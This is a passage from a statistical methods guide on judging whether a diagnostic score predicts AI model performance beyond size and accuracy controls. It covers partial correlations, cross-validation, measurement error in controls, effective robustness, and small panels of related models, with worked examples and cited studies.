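| Partial correlation | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| $R^2$, size alone | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| $R^2$, size and diagnostic | 0.641 | 0.714 |
| $F$ with 30 models | 0.1 | 7.0 |

B adds about fifty times as much as A, despite its weaker raw correlation. B's increment is significant with 30 models ($p \approx 0.013$), while A's would need almost a thousand models to reach significance.

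The coefficient's sign also needs checking. If A's correlation with the outcome were 0.60 instead of 0.70, it would be 0.08 below the expected 0.68. A's increment would then be sixteen times as large, but its coefficient would be negative. Among models of equal size, those with higher scores on A would do worse, which is the opposite of what the raw correlation suggests and probably of what A's inventors claimed.

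*Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) gives another formula for the increment, which shows how overlap with the controls reduces it. The formula multiplies the square of the diagnostic's standardised coefficient by the share of the diagnostic's variance that the controls don't predict. That share is 28% for A and 91% for B.

### Can a translated exam replace a local one?

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a common shortcut. To see how well a model works in Swedish or Estonian, developers often machine-translate the English exam questions in MMLU and test the model on those. Scores on the translated questions are easy to get, but strong models do well on almost any test, so their scores might correlate with results on local exams only because both reflect general ability.

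They tested 29 instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 123 billion parameters. The outcomes were scores on seven sets of questions written in Swedish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Danish or Norwegian, and the diagnostic was the MMLU score in the same language. The controls were the logarithm of total parameters and the model's score on Belebele, a reading comprehension test available in all five languages.

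They set the same criteria for all seven pairings:

- **Robust:** the F-test is significant, the 95% confidence interval for the diagnostic's coefficient excludes zero, and the coefficient stays positive and significant whichever of the 17 model families they leave out.
- **Marginal:** the F-test is significant, but the pairing fails at least one of the other conditions.
- **Null:** the F-test is not significant, and the confidence interval includes zero.

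| Local test | $R^2$, controls | $R^2$, with translated MMLU | Increment | Partial correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish entrance and licensing exams) | 0.856 | 0.984 | 0.128 | 0.94 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian exams) | 0.890 | 0.965 | 0.076 | 0.83 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes) | 0.934 | 0.975 | 0.041 | 0.79 | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian school exams) | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.024 | 0.73 | Robust |
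| INCLUDE (Estonian exams) | 0.818 | 0.877 | 0.059 | 0.57 | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest (citizenship and residence exams) | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.009 | 0.43 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts (Swedish people and events) | 0.353 | 0.388 | 0.035 | 0.23 | Null |

Skolprov and SwedishFacts give the clearest contrast because both comparisons use the same translated Swedish MMLU. For Skolprov, the controls left 14.4% of the variance unexplained, and the translated score accounted for almost nine tenths of that. For SwedishFacts, the controls left 64.7% unexplained, and the translated score accounted for about a twentieth of that, which was not significant ($p = 0.242$). Skolprov shares subjects such as science and medicine with MMLU, while almost all of SwedishFacts depends on local knowledge.

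The increment can mislead by itself. Exam-ET's increment, 0.024, is smaller than the 0.035 for SwedishFacts, yet the Exam-ET result is robust and the SwedishFacts result is null. The controls already explained 95.4% of the variance in Exam-ET scores, so no diagnostic could have added more than 0.046, and the translated score added about half of that. The $F$ value is about 29 for Exam-ET, compared with 1.4 for SwedishFacts. A report should therefore give the baseline $R^2$ and the partial correlation alongside the increment.

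The tests' rankings of the models would not have revealed these differences. Rank agreement with translated MMLU was almost identical for Skolprov and Exam-ET (Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.89 and 0.88), but the increment was five times as large for Skolprov. DanishCitizenTest had a rank agreement of 0.82 and an increment of less than 0.01.

The null result for SwedishFacts is weak evidence against a modest link, because with 29 models and two controls, a partial correlation has to exceed about 0.38 to be significant. SwedishFacts is also the only test with open-ended answers, and Thellmann and colleagues point out that this format may explain some of the difference from Skolprov.

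They also repeated the analysis with English MMLU scores as a third control, to check whether the translated score only reflected familiarity with MMLU's content. Six of the seven increments were significant, and SwedishFacts's again was not ($p = 0.092$). Five of the seven grew despite the extra control, with DanishCitizenTest's rising from 0.009 to 0.020. This is probably because two models with equal English scores differ on the Danish version mainly in how well they handle Danish. The control removes a part of the diagnostic that was irrelevant to the outcome, which leaves a better predictor.

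### Random numbers raise R-squared too

Adding a predictor can never lower $R^2$ on the models used for the fit. Least squares could always give the new predictor a coefficient of zero and leave the fit unchanged. In practice it finds some other coefficient that helps slightly, because even random numbers match the remaining errors a little by luck. With $c$ controls, a column of random numbers explains on average a share of

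$$\frac{1}{n - c - 1}$$

of the remaining variance. For the 29 models and two controls in the translation study, this is 1/26. Random numbers would therefore have added about 0.025 to the $R^2$ for SwedishFacts, not much less than the 0.035 that translated MMLU added. For Exam-ET they would have added less than 0.002, compared with an actual 0.024.

The problem grows with the number of predictors. In the same panel, a diagnostic made up of ten random scores would explain 38% of the remaining variance. Confidence intervals don't fix this. Thellmann and colleagues deliberately don't use the interval for $\Delta R^2$ as a test, because $\Delta R^2$ can't be negative and its interval will rarely include negative values.

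The F-test allows for this kind of luck. Cross-validation does so more directly by measuring how well the diagnostic predicts outcomes for models that played no part in the fit:

1. Divide the panel into perhaps five groups of models.
2. Set one group aside, fit both regressions on the others, and use each regression to predict the outcomes in the group set aside.
3. Repeat for each group, so that every model has one prediction from each regression.
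4. Compute $R^2$ for the two sets of predictions and subtract.

This increment can be negative, meaning the diagnostic made the predictions worse. Both regressions should use the same groups. *Predicting Long-Term ADAS-Cog Change From Early Response After Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (2026), a study of treatment for Alzheimer's disease, is a good template because it compared four sets of predictors on the same 91 participants, with the same splits, preprocessing and tuning procedure. Step 2 should include anything the researcher estimates from the data, such as the benchmark weights in a capability score. Otherwise, information about the held-out models leaks into the fit.

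Cross-validation can eliminate many candidates. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) used it to test scores built from a survey on public employees' pension choices. The study measured how much each score increased AUC, the probability that a prediction ranks a random person who accepted above a random person who didn't. A score for being locked in by years of service added 0.114 and one for financial literacy added 0.082, but the scores for employment context and overall perceived generosity behaved like noise.

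### When the control has the wrong shape

Cross-validation doesn't protect against a control that enters the regression in the wrong form. Suppose that $s$ is log parameter count, standardised and normally distributed, and that the outcome and the diagnostic both follow the same curve:

$$s + \tfrac{1}{2}(s^2 - 1) + \text{noise}$$

The noise has a variance of 0.5 and is independent for the two. The diagnostic therefore contains only size and noise, so its increment should be zero.

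A regression that controls only for a linear effect of $s$ explains half of the variance in the outcome. Its errors and the diagnostic both contain the curved part of the effect, so they have a partial correlation of 0.5. Adding the diagnostic raises $R^2$ from 0.50 to 0.625, enough to pass the F-test easily in a panel of 29 models. The false increment would also survive cross-validation, because the held-out models follow the same curve. Adding $s^2$ to the controls raises $R^2$ to 0.75, and the diagnostic's increment disappears.

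Real relations can bend more sharply than this. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A single straight line would leave large errors on both sides of the bend, and any diagnostic that distinguished models near the bend from the rest would seem to explain those errors.

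The simplest check is to plot the baseline regression's errors against each control. If they follow a curve, the researcher can add a squared term or a spline (a smooth curve made of short pieces). If the control is an accuracy, stretching the scale near 0% and 100% often straightens the relation. Replacing values with ranks helps when the relation never changes direction. Small panels can't support many extra terms, but they can usually support one squared term for size. Thellmann and colleagues entered both of their controls as straight lines, so testing for curvature would be a useful further check on their four robust results.

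### Many versions of one score

Most diagnostics come in several versions. For example, a score that can be computed on four layers, with three collections of text and two ways of scaling the values, has 24 versions. If none of them adds anything and their results are independent, the probability that at least one is significant at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 71\%$. Versions of one score are usually correlated, so the real probability is lower but still well above 5%.

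One remedy is to choose the version of the diagnostic on some of the models and test it on the rest. In cross-validation, this means repeating the choice in each round without using the held-out group. The other remedy is to commit in advance to the version, the test and the controls.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) had such a plan, but its data could not test one of the three predictions registered in advance. The study trained small image classifiers in three ways, including one in which a model learns to copy another's attention maps (records of which parts of an image the network draws on at each step). The prediction was that a diagnostic of the attention maps would predict how much accuracy a model loses on unfamiliar kinds of image. But the diagnostic hardly varied among models trained in the same way, so it effectively had only three values, one for each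 training method, and any correlation would just have compared the methods. Ponnock reported that the question remained unanswered, instead of searching for a version of the diagnostic that gave a result, and listed every change to the plan in an appendix.

### Counting only what accuracy doesn't predict

Some researchers build the control into the outcome by predicting each model's performance from its accuracy and studying only the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted values. The best-known example is effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced to compare how well image classifiers perform when the kind of pictures changes.

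They give an example of why this is necessary. One model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the changed one. Another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the changed pictures, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. To compare such models, they define

$$\rho = \text{acc}_2 - \beta(\text{acc}_1)$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the changed one. The function $\beta$ gives the changed-test accuracy that an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would have. They estimate it from 78 models trained without any special method for improving robustness, using a straight line on the logit scale, $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$.

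*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49 for average accuracy over several changed versions of ImageNet. For a model with 76% standard accuracy, the calculation is:

1. Convert to the logit scale: $\ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15$.
2. Apply the line: $0.76 \times 1.15 - 1.49 = -0.61$.
3. Convert back: $1/(1 + e^{0.61}) = 35\%$.

If the model scores 45% on the changed pictures, its effective robustness is 10 percentage points. A model with 85% standard accuracy that also scores 45% on the changed pictures has an effective robustness of about −1 percentage point, because the line predicts 46%.

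Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions. Among ordinary models, accuracy on the original ImageNet test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way ($r^2 = 1.00$ after rounding). On unaltered photographs, most methods that claimed to improve robustness raised accuracy little beyond what accuracy on the original test set predicted. The main exception was training on much more data, but the largest such gains on ImageNetV2 were around 2 points.

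They also tested two popular robustness diagnostics: accuracy on artificially corrupted images and resistance to adversarial attacks (tiny changes designed to fool a network). After they removed what standard accuracy predicted, the two scores correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 at only 0.24 and −0.05. A developer who already knew a model's standard accuracy would therefore have learned very little from either score about how the model would handle new photographs. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar result for rephrased inputs, where robustness depends mainly on how well the model does the task.

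Anyone testing a diagnostic against an outcome's residuals also needs to remove the effect of accuracy from the diagnostic. In the earlier example, correlating diagnostic A with the outcome's residuals without this step gives 0.03, half its partial correlation. The more a diagnostic overlaps with the controls, the more skipping this step understates its value. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026) skipped it when correlating parameter count with the part of scale robustness that accuracy doesn't predict. But the result, −0.046, is so close to zero that correcting it probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

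A high residual also doesn't prove that a model is better. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that uses the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But for ResNet-50 networks, that training lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points. The networks had lost so much standard accuracy that the line predicted even worse results. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, the change in $\text{acc}_2$ that a method produces.

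### How far to trust the accuracy trend

Measuring effective robustness requires a reliable trend as a baseline. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models and found such trends for many changes in the data. For several new versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, the linear trend had an $R^2$ above 0.99. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of CIFAR-10 data moved it along the same line.

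They also found exceptions. On tissue slides from a hospital that was absent from the training data, models with 95% standard accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95%. When the trend is that loose, a model's residual is not very informative. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found cases where more accurate models did worse on the changed data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced this reversal with handwritten digits by combining wrong labels with colours that were a misleading clue to the digit. The normal trend returned when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that misleading clues can also bend the trend into a moon shape, in which case residuals from a straight line would partly reflect the bend.

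The definition of the residual can reverse a finding. Ponnock measured robustness as the ratio $\text{acc}_2/\text{acc}_1$, and among 15 models trained to copy attention maps, this ratio correlated at 0.978 with training length. When Ponnock used residuals from the accuracy trend instead, the correlation was between −0.56 and −0.85, depending on which models set the trend. The ratio doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. On the line from *Interpreting CLIP*, it rises from 0.46 at 76% accuracy to 0.54 at 85%, although effective robustness is zero at both points. The residuals are also imprecise, because Ponnock's 24 models covered too narrow a range of accuracy to fix the trend precisely. Ponnock reports both versions and bases the main conclusions on models of nearly equal accuracy.

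The choice of accuracy test also matters. CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, had shown exceptional effective robustness given their ImageNet accuracy. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) pointed out that many of these models had never trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet accuracy understated their ability. CLIP models trained on a collection called YFCC looked more robust than ImageNet models when the control was ImageNet accuracy, but less robust when it was accuracy on YFCC images.

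They then controlled for accuracy on both kinds of image. The average effective robustness of models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, fell from 5.96 points to zero. Using both accuracies also gave far better predictions than using one. For ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, $R^2$ rose from 0.216 to 0.982.

Shi and colleagues fitted the trend to the LAION and ImageNet models together, so accuracy on LAION images might have absorbed whatever set the LAION models apart. Their results for downloaded models not used in the fit partly answer this objection. The average effective robustness of LAION-trained models from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, though 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R. The method also requires knowing what each model was trained on, which they acknowledge is impossible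 for models with private training data.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) seems to suggest the opposite. It removed the training images that most resembled the test images, and the CLIP models still generalised far better than ImageNet-trained models with matched performance. The two results are compatible if broad training data gives models an ability that affects their accuracy on LAION images but not on ImageNet. In that case, LAION accuracy is a sound control for predicting how a model will handle new pictures. But it may also mediate the benefit of broad training data, so the zero increment doesn't mean that such data fails to make models more robust.

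## Allow for controls that are measured badly

A benchmark score only approximates a model's ability, so controlling for the score removes only part of ability's influence. A diagnostic that is just another rough measure of ability can pick up some of what remains and so seem to add something. Epidemiologists call this *residual confounding*.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. Over 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, the false link remained after this second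 control 92% of the time.

The ratings had a *reliability* of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance was signal and the rest was noise that would change if people rated the same days again. Westfall and Yarkoni consider 0.40 fairly typical of a single questionnaire item, while 0.8 is conventionally acceptable for a scale that combines several items.

### How a worthless diagnostic passes

Suppose ability correlates at 0.8 with both a diagnostic and an outcome, and nothing else connects them. Their raw correlation is then $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and controlling for ability itself would reduce it to zero. The researcher has only a benchmark score with a reliability of 0.8, which correlates with ability at $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$. The score therefore correlates with the diagnostic and with the outcome at $0.8 \times 0.89 = 0.72$, and the partial correlation is

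$$\frac{0.64 - 0.72^2}{1 - 0.72^2} = \frac{0.64 - 0.512}{1 - 0.512} = 0.26$$

With 100 models, a partial correlation of 0.26 is significant at the 1% level. The table gives the result for other reliabilities, along with the approximate chance that a panel of independent models produces a significant result at the 5% level.

| Reliability of the control | Partial correlation | 30 models | 100 models | 300 models |
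|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 7% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 12% | 32% | 74% |
| 0.80 | 0.26 | 28% | 75% | over 99% |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 62% | 99% | over 99% |

Adding models makes the false finding look more certain, because the true partial correlation given the noisy control is 0.26, and a larger panel estimates it more precisely. Cross-validation doesn't help either, because the control is just as noisy in the held-out models.

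The damage is smaller when the links are weaker. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated false-positive rates for predictors and controls that are equally unreliable. At a reliability of 0.8, the rate was 7% with 30 observations and correlations of 0.6, and 16% with 3,000 observations and correlations of 0.3. It reached 76% at a reliability of 0.4, with correlations of only 0.2 and 30,000 observations. The rate typically peaks at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. Below that range, it falls because noise hides all relationships, including the false one.

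Reporting estimates instead of significance tests doesn't avoid the problem. In one of their examples the true partial correlation was 0.01, but the average estimate was 0.22, and 95% of estimates fell between 0.02 and 0.40.

Westfall and Yarkoni also examine two common arguments that fail for related reasons. Two scores can measure the same thing even if each is significant when controlling for the other. If both measure the same trait with a reliability of 0.8, and the trait correlates with the outcome at 0.5, both will be significant in more than 65% of studies with 300 observations. Similarly, a new score isn't necessarily better than an old one when only the new one is significant. Concluding that it is better can have an error rate above 50%. The proper test is whether the two partial correlations differ.

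Biologists may have been misled by a badly measured control. Highly expressed genes evolve slowly, and cells cope less well without them. Several studies had found that a gene's dispensability still predicted its rate of evolution after controlling for expression. But Drummond, Raval and Wilke point out in *A single determinant for the rate of yeast protein evolution* that different laboratories' measurements of yeast gene expression correlated at only 0.39 to 0.68. They simulated 3,000 genes in which dispensability depended only on expression and noise, and got a partial correlation of 0.23, close to the published value of 0.24. The published correlation was therefore no evidence that dispensability has an effect, though it may still have one.

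The 0.26 in the worked example reflects a real improvement in prediction, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the diagnostic measures something other than ability. For an engineer who has only the benchmark score, adding the diagnostic raises the explained variance from 51.2% to 54.6%, just as shoe size is useful when the birth records are rough. A second benchmark of the same quality would raise it further, to 56.9%.

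### How noisy the usual controls are

Parameter count is a poor measure of ability across model generations. Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac, who extracted a general-ability factor from the benchmark results of 591 models and found that parameter count explained only 25% of its variance. If parameter count were the only control in the worked example and explained the same share of the variance in ability, controlling for it would lower the correlation only from 0.64 to 0.57. The errors are also systematic, because newer models are more capable for their size.

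Benchmark scores vary by luck, which matters more when the models in the panel have similar accuracies. On a 1,000-question test, the score of a model that is 60% accurate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The reliability of the scores is then 0.98 if the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, but drops to 0.79 if the standard deviation is only 3 points. Rerunning a large test usually changes little. *GIM* (2026) ran each model five times on 820 questions and found that a single run would have ranked the models in much the same order.

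The choice of prompt can cause larger errors, and adding questions doesn't fix them. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared 15 open models on 2,365 school science questions. Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but led by 16.6 points when it contained two. They found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, most of them involving that Llama model. Using a single AI judge causes a similar problem. If the judge favours certain models, adding questions doesn't average out the bias, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) concludes that having only one judge limits how reliable a benchmark can be.

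A perfectly repeatable score can still be a bad measure of ability. If test questions leaked into a model's training data, its score will be too high every time. Agreement between different benchmarks is therefore a more informative check on a control than repeatability. If two benchmarks measure ability equally well and share nothing else, the correlation between them equals the reliability of each as a measure of ability. The capability benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used for chat models had an average correlation of 0.675, well below 0.8. Controlling for only one of them in the worked example would leave a partial correlation of 0.37.

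Training compute figures are often outsiders' estimates. If the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, and compute in the panel typically varies by a factor of ten around the average, their reliability is about 0.92. With the same error, reliability falls to about 0.7 if compute varies by only a factor of three.

### Better controls and their costs

The simplest remedy is to average several benchmarks. If one benchmark has a reliability of $\rho_1$ and the errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $K$:

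$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1 + (K-1)\rho_1}$$

With $\rho_1 = 0.675$, twelve benchmarks together have a reliability of 0.96, and the false partial correlation in the worked example drops from 0.37 to 0.06. The main drawback is the computing needed to run them. The formula overestimates reliability if the benchmarks share a flaw, such as leaked questions or a multiple-choice format that some models handle badly.

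Adding another measure of ability is also a good way to check a published increment, which should shrink if it comes from residual confounding. The increments that Thellmann and colleagues found mostly grew when they added English MMLU scores, which makes it less likely that translated exams predict local exams only through general ability.

Latent-variable models, also called structural equation models, estimate ability and its relationship to the outcome together, treating each benchmark score as ability plus error. Westfall and Yarkoni tried this on 604 people who had taken two personality questionnaires. Both questionnaires measure three supposedly identical traits, including extraversion. The two versions of a trait often seemed to predict behaviour independently of each other in ordinary regressions, but almost never did in the latent-variable models. Honesty-humility, an extra trait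 in one questionnaire, still predicted some behaviours, so the method doesn't reject every added predictor.

But these models need a lot of data, and few panels of AI models are large enough. Westfall and Yarkoni estimate that detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 80 observations with a perfectly measured control, 180 with a control reliability of 0.8, and 1,200 with a reliability of 0.4.

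Extracting a capability score first and then using it as an ordinary control biases the adjusted coefficient, however large the sample is, because the score still contains error (Song and Hong, 2026, *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates*). Their correction removed 66% to 95% of the bias in simulations, but it requires a correct model of how each test relates to the underlying ability.

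If the control's reliability $\rho$ is known, a researcher can correct the partial correlation directly. In the notation used for nested models, with outcome $y$, diagnostic $d$ and control $z$, it becomes

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\rho\, r_{yd} - r_{yz}\, r_{dz}}{\sqrt{(\rho - r_{yz}^2)(\rho - r_{dz}^2)}}$$

In the worked example, the true reliability, $\rho = 0.8$, gives the correct result of zero. Assuming 0.9 instead gives 0.16, and assuming 0.7 gives −0.34. Guessing too low can therefore produce a larger error than not correcting at all.

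Li and Ni found the same fragility when they corrected ordinary correlations by dividing them by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. They correlated two measures of how hard an image is for a network to learn, separately for each of 100 image classes. The correction produced impossible correlations, above 1 in magnitude, in 70 classes, because some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then using reliability estimates that err on the high side. In simulations with 500 units, this rule more than halved the error. With 50 units and low reliability, it usually resulted in no correction. In *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, Moss (2019) adds that the usual confidence intervals for corrected correlations are untrustworthy in small samples, partly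 because they are calculated as if the reliabilities were known.

### How bad would the control have to be?

A researcher who doesn't know the control's reliability can still work out how low it would have to be to explain the whole increment. Setting the corrected partial correlation to zero gives

$$\rho^* = \frac{r_{yz}\, r_{dz}}{r_{yd}}$$

For diagnostic A from the example of nested models, where the control was size, $\rho^* = (0.80 \times 0.85)/0.70 = 0.97$, so even a very reliable control could leave an increment as large as A's. For diagnostic B, $\rho^* = (0.80 \times 0.30)/0.50 = 0.48$. But a control that correlates at 0.80 with the outcome must have a reliability of at least $0.80^2 = 0.64$, because random noise can't predict the outcome. Random error in the control therefore can't explain all of B's increment. Systematic error still could, for example if B identifies recent models.

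With several controls, the researcher can refit a latent-variable model over a range of assumed reliabilities. Westfall and Yarkoni did this for a model predicting illegal drug use from personality traits. They found that honesty-humility improved on the other traits only if the reliabilities were at least 0.78. The actual reliabilities averaged 0.74, so the evidence that honesty-humility added anything was weak at best.

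A similar calculation works for a confounder that nobody measured. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of feedback on Reddit posts, estimated that an unmeasured confounder would have to explain more than 13% of the remaining variance to cancel most of its main effects. The strongest confounder it measured explained 12%. The margin is narrow, but readers can at least judge whether a stronger, unmeasured confounder is plausible.

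### A noisy diagnostic can hide a real increment

Noise in the diagnostic has the opposite effect. It shrinks the partial correlation, and controlling for other variables makes the shrinkage worse. Suppose a noise-free version of a diagnostic would have a partial correlation of 0.40 with the outcome, but the actual version has a reliability of 0.6 and the controls predict 40% of its variance. The controls can remove only signal, so the remaining 60% of the variance is 20% signal and 40% noise. Because only a third of the remainder is signal, the partial correlation shrinks to $0.40 \times \sqrt{1/3} = 0.23$. It would take about 74 models for that correlation to be significant, instead of 26.

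Automatic interpretability scores may be noisier than that. They rate the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into many features, ideally one per concept. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation, and another tests whether the explanation predicts the feature's activity. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored roughly 250 features in each of two models, changing one part of this procedure at a time. They used four text corpora, five random draws of example texts, two explainer models, and three paraphrases of each explanation plus the original.

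They measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the procedure changes. They call values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B:

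| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation tests whether the explanation predicts how strongly a feature activates. Detection tests whether it distinguishes texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Fuzzing tests whether the right words are marked within a text. Purity tests whether strong activations occur only with the concept.

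Most scores stayed reliable under rewording, but none was reliable when the example texts changed. For one feature, five draws of example texts led to almost identical explanations, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so comparing explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the detection score on Pythia would have to be averaged over about 19 draws to reach a reliability of 0.8.

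The corpus results are harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found that even between two corpora of general web text, the ten best features for simulation overlapped less than expected by chance.

These figures are for single features, while a diagnostic of a whole model would average over many. Across draws on Pythia, the average detection score ranged only from 0.61 to 0.63, but the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Independent random errors would nearly cancel out over more than 200 features, so something must have shifted most of them together. The ICC used for draws counts a shared shift as noise, which makes simulation look less reliable than it would if every feature were scored under the same conditions. But the features' rankings were also unstable, so the shift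 doesn't fully explain simulation's low ICC.

For a score that compares models, the researcher should repeat the whole measurement on each model with several draws and compute the ICC across models. The repeats should vary whatever would differ in practice, including the explainer if other teams will use their own. If the ICC is low, an increment near zero may only mean that the measurement was too noisy to detect a real increment. In that case, averaging more draws is a better next step than dropping the diagnostic.

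## Handle small panels and related models

Researchers typically test a diagnostic on 20 to 40 models from a handful of developers. Even with perfect measurements, so few models give only a rough estimate of how much the diagnostic adds beyond size and accuracy. Models from the same developer also tend to share training data, methods and sometimes weights, so 40 related models can provide much less information than 40 unrelated ones.

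### How large an increment can a panel detect?

The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out a simple approximation for the uncertainty of a correlation. Let $r$ be the partial correlation between diagnostic and outcome in a panel of $n$ models with $c$ controls. Then

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

varies from panel to panel with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-c-3}$. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that level in 80% of panels, the true $z$ has to be about 2.80 standard errors from zero.

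With 19 models and one control, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{15} = 0.26$. The true $z$ then has to be about 0.72, which corresponds to a partial correlation of 0.62. The same calculation for other panels gives:

| Models | Controls | Smallest significant partial correlation | Smallest detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 29 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
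| 100 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

A diagnostic with a partial correlation of 0.62 explains 38% of the variance that the controls leave unexplained, and few diagnostics do that well. Diagnostic B from the section on nested models has a partial correlation of 0.45 and would fail to reach significance in about 30% of 30-model panels.

A null result on a small panel doesn't show that a diagnostic is redundant. If the estimated partial correlation is 0.10 with 19 models and one control, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.38 to 0.54, so the diagnostic might add nothing or explain up to 29% of the remaining variance. To claim redundancy, a researcher has to name in advance the smallest partial correlation that would matter, then show that the interval excludes anything larger. If that value is 0.2 and there are two controls, the usual test (with a 90% interval) needs at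 least 71 models, even when the estimate is exactly zero.

Small panels also exaggerate the increments they detect. If the true partial correlation is 0.30, a panel of 19 models has only a 22% chance of giving a significant result, and any positive estimate that reaches significance must be at least 0.47, over 50% above the true value. A second team that chooses its panel size based on the published estimate will probably use too few models and fail to replicate the result.

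Each control reduces precision about as much as losing one model, so adding two or three does little harm. But with 20 models and two controls, adding separate coefficients for ten developers raises the smallest detectable partial correlation from 0.62 to 0.82.

### Relatives are not separate observations

All these figures assume that the models are independent, but related models may not be. Biologists had the same problem with related species. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) imagined a study of whether brain size follows body size in eight species that form four pairs of close relatives. An ordinary regression has $8 - 2 = 6$ degrees of freedom, but the species in each pair are nearly duplicates, so the data support only about $4 - 2 = 2$.

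Felsenstein's worst case has 40 species in two groups of 20. He simulated two traits that drifted at random, and an ordinary regression showed a significant relationship between them. There was no relationship within either group. The overall relationship arose because the two groups had different averages, and a straight line always fits two points. He estimated that the 40 species were equivalent to about three independent observations. Using ranks hardly helped, and drawing the species at random would not help either.

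The AI equivalent is a panel of 20 models fine-tuned from one base model and 20 from another. Any two scores on which the base models happen to differ will correlate strongly across the panel.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss of information. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to test prompts written from shared templates:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

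Here $m$ is the average number of observations per group and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between groups. With 25 prompts per template and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal sample size.

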